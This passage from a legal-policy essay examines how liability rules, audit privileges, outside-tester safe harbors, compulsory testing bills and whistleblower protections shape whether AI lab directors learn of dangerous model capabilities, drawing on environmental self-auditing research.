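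Arlen's duties avoid much of this problem because they concern lawbreaking, which directors aren't free to choose, and because they regulate what the board hears, not what it decides. But the focus on lawbreaking also makes them less useful at an AI lab, because a model's ability to help novices with a weapon is not a violation. Under her rules, the directors would have to hear that the lab had skipped a test required by California's SB 53, but they might never hear what a completed test had found. If a court extended the duties to dangerous results, it would be deciding which business risks deserve a board's time, and Bainbridge's objection would be much stronger. A legislature could more safely require labs to report certain results to their directors.

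### A bigger fine for not looking

The Coors Brewing Company paid for an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the problem, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have known about.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) explains why ordinary fines discourage this kind of review. In its model, a firm has to investigate before it can fix anything, but investigating also makes the regulator more likely to catch the firm, as in Arlen's work on employees' crimes.

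Suppose a firm is causing harm of 100 and could fix the problem for 60 if it found the source. The regulator has a 30% chance of catching a firm that has investigated and a 15% chance of catching one that hasn't. (The chances come from the article, but the harm and the cost are invented.) The fine must be about 333 for a firm that knows about the harm to pay 100 on average. A firm that never investigates then expects to pay only 50, less than the 60 it would spend on the fix. It will refuse even a free investigation, although society would gain 40 from one.

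Fixing some harms also costs more than the damage they do. A firm that finds such a harm won't fix it, so finding it only makes a fine more likely. A negligence rule removes this second problem but not the first.

The solution in the model is to fine a firm more if it didn't investigate. With fines of 333 for a firm that looked and 667 for one that didn't, both expect to pay 100, so neither gains by staying ignorant. But regulators usually can't tell how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three kinds of indirect evidence:

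- **How the regulator found the violation.** Suppose revealing documents play a part in 70% of the cases against firms that investigated, and in 20% of the cases against firms that didn't. The regulator could charge 133 when it had the help of such documents and 800 when it didn't, and both kinds of firm would again expect to pay 100. (The article's text puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but its arithmetic requires one and one-third.)
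- **Whether the firm disclosed it.** A discount for disclosure rewards firms that investigate, since a firm that hasn't looked has nothing to disclose. But firms might confess to minor problems to distract the regulator from serious ones.
- **Whether the firm would have fixed it.** Under "inverse negligence", a firm pays extra for a harm that it would have fixed if it had known about it.

Directors currently face almost the opposite of the first rule. An alarming report in the board's papers helps a stockholder prove that the directors knew of the danger. Pfaff and Sanchirico would treat the same report as a reason for leniency, because it is evidence that somebody looked for the danger.

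Inverse negligence is closer to an information-systems claim, since both punish ignorance. It would be hardest on directors who avoided a test that would have led them to install cheap filters. Their best defense would be that they would have released the model without filters even if they had known the test results, and few directors would want to say that in court.

The model also assumes that fines can be as large as necessary, which seriously limits its application to director liability. A penalty eight times the size of the harm does little to deter directors who expect insurers to pay it.

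### Forgiveness for polluters

The Environmental Protection Agency took a milder approach in its 1995 Audit Policy. The agency waives the part of a penalty based on how serious the violation was if the company found the violation through a systematic audit and meets eight other conditions. The company must disclose the violation within 21 days and usually fix it within 60. A company that found the violation some other way can still get a 75% reduction. The agency may still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

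The 21 days start when any employee, officer or director has good reason to believe that a violation may have occurred, so directors can't give the company more time by staying ignorant.

Many states went further. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reports that by August 2001, 25 states had created a privilege that kept companies' environmental audits out of evidence, and 21 offered some immunity from penalties. The federal agency called such laws overbroad and threatened to take back regulatory powers it had given the states that adopted them.

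Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the federal policy between 1995 and 2020, according to an agency figure quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. But most of the early disclosures were minor. Pfaff and colleagues found that 91.5% of disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17% of those the agency uncovered through ordinary enforcement. In one list of 600 disclosed violations, 511 were a telephone company's failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The agency also proposed smaller penalties for disclosed violations, even before any discount.

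This could mean that companies looked only for minor problems, or that they found serious ones and quietly fixed or hid them. Either way, forgiveness did not bring many serious violations to the government's attention.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement toward other companies. A 2008 version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records. The policy may therefore have been better at identifying careful companies than at reforming careless ones.

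Fear of getting caught also seems to matter, because forgiveness is more attractive when there is a real chance of punishment. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007) cites earlier research that found facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted them.

Guerrero and Innes provide the most useful evidence on the state laws. They followed industries in different states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. A company that expects forgiveness for almost anything has less reason to prevent violations. States that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution, but the contrast between limited and sweeping immunity fits the theory well.

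Copying the federal policy without major changes would do little for an AI lab. It excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent danger, the ones a lab's directors would worry about most. It also gives no credit for violations a company finds through legally required tests, and SB 53 already requires labs to run the tests they promise.

### Would a privilege for AI tests produce more testing?

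A lawmaker could still borrow the states' idea and stop plaintiffs from using a lab's dangerous-capability evaluations as evidence. Guerrero and Innes's findings give this some support. If directors knew that a bad result could never appear in a stockholder's complaint, they would have less reason to avoid learning of it.

However, the privilege would probably produce more secrecy than testing. Labs already run many of these tests for reasons that have little to do with stockholder suits, so much of the privilege would cover work they would have done anyway. The secrecy would also leave outsiders with much less information than it does when a company hides an environmental audit. An inspector can measure what comes out of a smokestack without reading the audit, but outsiders often can't test a model with its safeguards removed.

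The privilege could even make ignorance safer. Stockholders use board papers to show that directors never asked about a central risk. If a court let a lab withhold every document that discussed evaluations, stockholders would struggle to distinguish a board that had studied the results from one that had never requested them. Directors who had responded well to the results would need those same documents to defend themselves.

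A narrower protection might work better. A lab could keep a test result out of a stockholder suit only if it had promptly sent the result to a regulator and acted on it. Stockholders could still see whether the board had asked for tests. Only directors who sought test results and acted on them would then benefit.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good records already reduce a lab's legal risk. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This is a good answer to lawyers who think boards should write down as little as possible, but it is most convincing for companies that handled their risks well. The paper also describes how "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge continued in Japanese nuclear regulation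 before the Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance procedures.

The Federation of American Scientists has objected that AI companies forbid researchers to check whether their models can be made to threaten national security. A safe harbor would protect outside researchers who do this responsibly from lawsuits or from losing their accounts. Directors would then gain less from ignorance, because someone else might find and publish the danger anyway. The main risk is that careless or malicious people would claim the same protection, so lawmakers would have to define responsible research carefully.

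### Taking the choice away from the board

A board can't decline a test that the law requires someone else to run. The United States has moved partway toward such a system. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

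A lab's directors can hardly treat such a framework as purely voluntary. The government might learn of a danger before they do, which would make their ignorance look worse. But the framework gives them little guidance on what to ask for, partly because the administration has refused to release information about it, as The Information reported in November.

Outside audits are also becoming harder to avoid. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had urged the Senate in September to make audits compulsory and independent.

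Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to have the Department of Energy run compulsory testing. Hashim and colleagues compare three newer proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

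| Proposal | Who would test models | What a developer would need before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standard to meet, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the company | Compliance with government safety standards |

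None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal support from both parties, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says it would include civil penalties. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow given the pace of AI progress.

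Any of the three could turn a dangerous capability into a legal risk. If the government had blocked a model and the directors knowingly released it, they could no longer call the release a business decision, and they might face prosecution. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set penalties of up to $10 million per day for violating an emergency order and made willful violations a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A prosecutor might then use the doctrine of willful blindness against, for example, an executive who avoided opening the order.

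Compulsory testing also has weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on methods that don't yet exist for evaluating severe risks. If the government requires a poor test, passing it may reassure directors and give them an excuse not to ask for a better test. Independent testers may also be lenient with a developer that chooses and pays them. Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, but they need enough skilled staff to keep up with several labs.

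A law could also leave directors uninformed. An agency can deal only with a lab's managers, who may resolve a problem without telling the board how serious it was.

### Employees who go around management

Employees can inform directors when managers won't. SB 53 already gives some safety staff an anonymous channel whose reports reach the board, and federal proposals would add protection against retaliation. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call the bill of the same name the first federal bill written for insiders at frontier AI companies. They think it already does most of what a strong law should, but it could fail to protect two important groups: evaluators whom a lab hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

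Both gaps matter for a board. An outside evaluator may be the first to see that a model is dangerous, and may also be easy to replace. The strongest reports under SB 53 would be about a lab breaking its own framework, which violates state law.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, which preceded the FRONTIER Act, also included whistleblower protections. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes them as raising leading state rules to a national standard.

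Whistleblower protections make it harder for directors to stay ignorant, and a director who ignored a report would have a weak defense. But stronger protections could also discourage a lab from testing. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, investigating is risky for a firm partly because the employees who do it may report what they find. A manager who worried about leaks could order fewer tests or let fewer people see the results. Whistleblower laws therefore work better when the lab also has to run the tests.

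### What each rule changes for a director

For a director deciding whether to look for dangerous capabilities, the downsides of a bad result include delay and the cost of safeguards as well as the legal risk of having known.

| Rule | Cost of testing | Penalty for ignorance | Price of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arlen's specific duties | Little change | Higher | Little change |
| Reduced penalties for companies that disclose | Little change | Higher by comparison | Lower |
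| Broad privilege for AI evaluations | Little change | Possibly lower | Lower |
| Safe harbor for outside testers | Lower, if outsiders do some of the work | Higher | Little change |
| Compulsory tests, with power to block a release | The company pays whether or not the directors look | Higher | The company must respond whether or not the directors look |
| Whistleblower protection | Little change | Higher | Higher |

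Arlen's duties, the safe harbor and whistleblower protection make ignorance riskier, but they don't make a bad test result less expensive. They may not be enough, because directors rarely pay damages, and in the earlier model of the board's choice, the cost of acting on a bad result mattered more than the cost of the test.

Compulsory testing with a power to block releases is the only rule here that directly addresses the cost of adding safeguards and delaying a release. If the lab has to add safeguards anyway, its directors gain nothing by refusing to read the test report. Delay also puts the lab at less of a disadvantage when its American competitors face the same rule, though foreign labs might not. The rule works only if the regulator uses a test good enough to find the danger.

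Lawmakers could require, without waiting for better tests, that a lab's directors receive any safety results the lab gives a regulator, before they or management decide on a release. This would work much like Arlen's reporting duty but cover dangers as well as violations. A judge enforcing it would only have to check whether the directors received the results in time.
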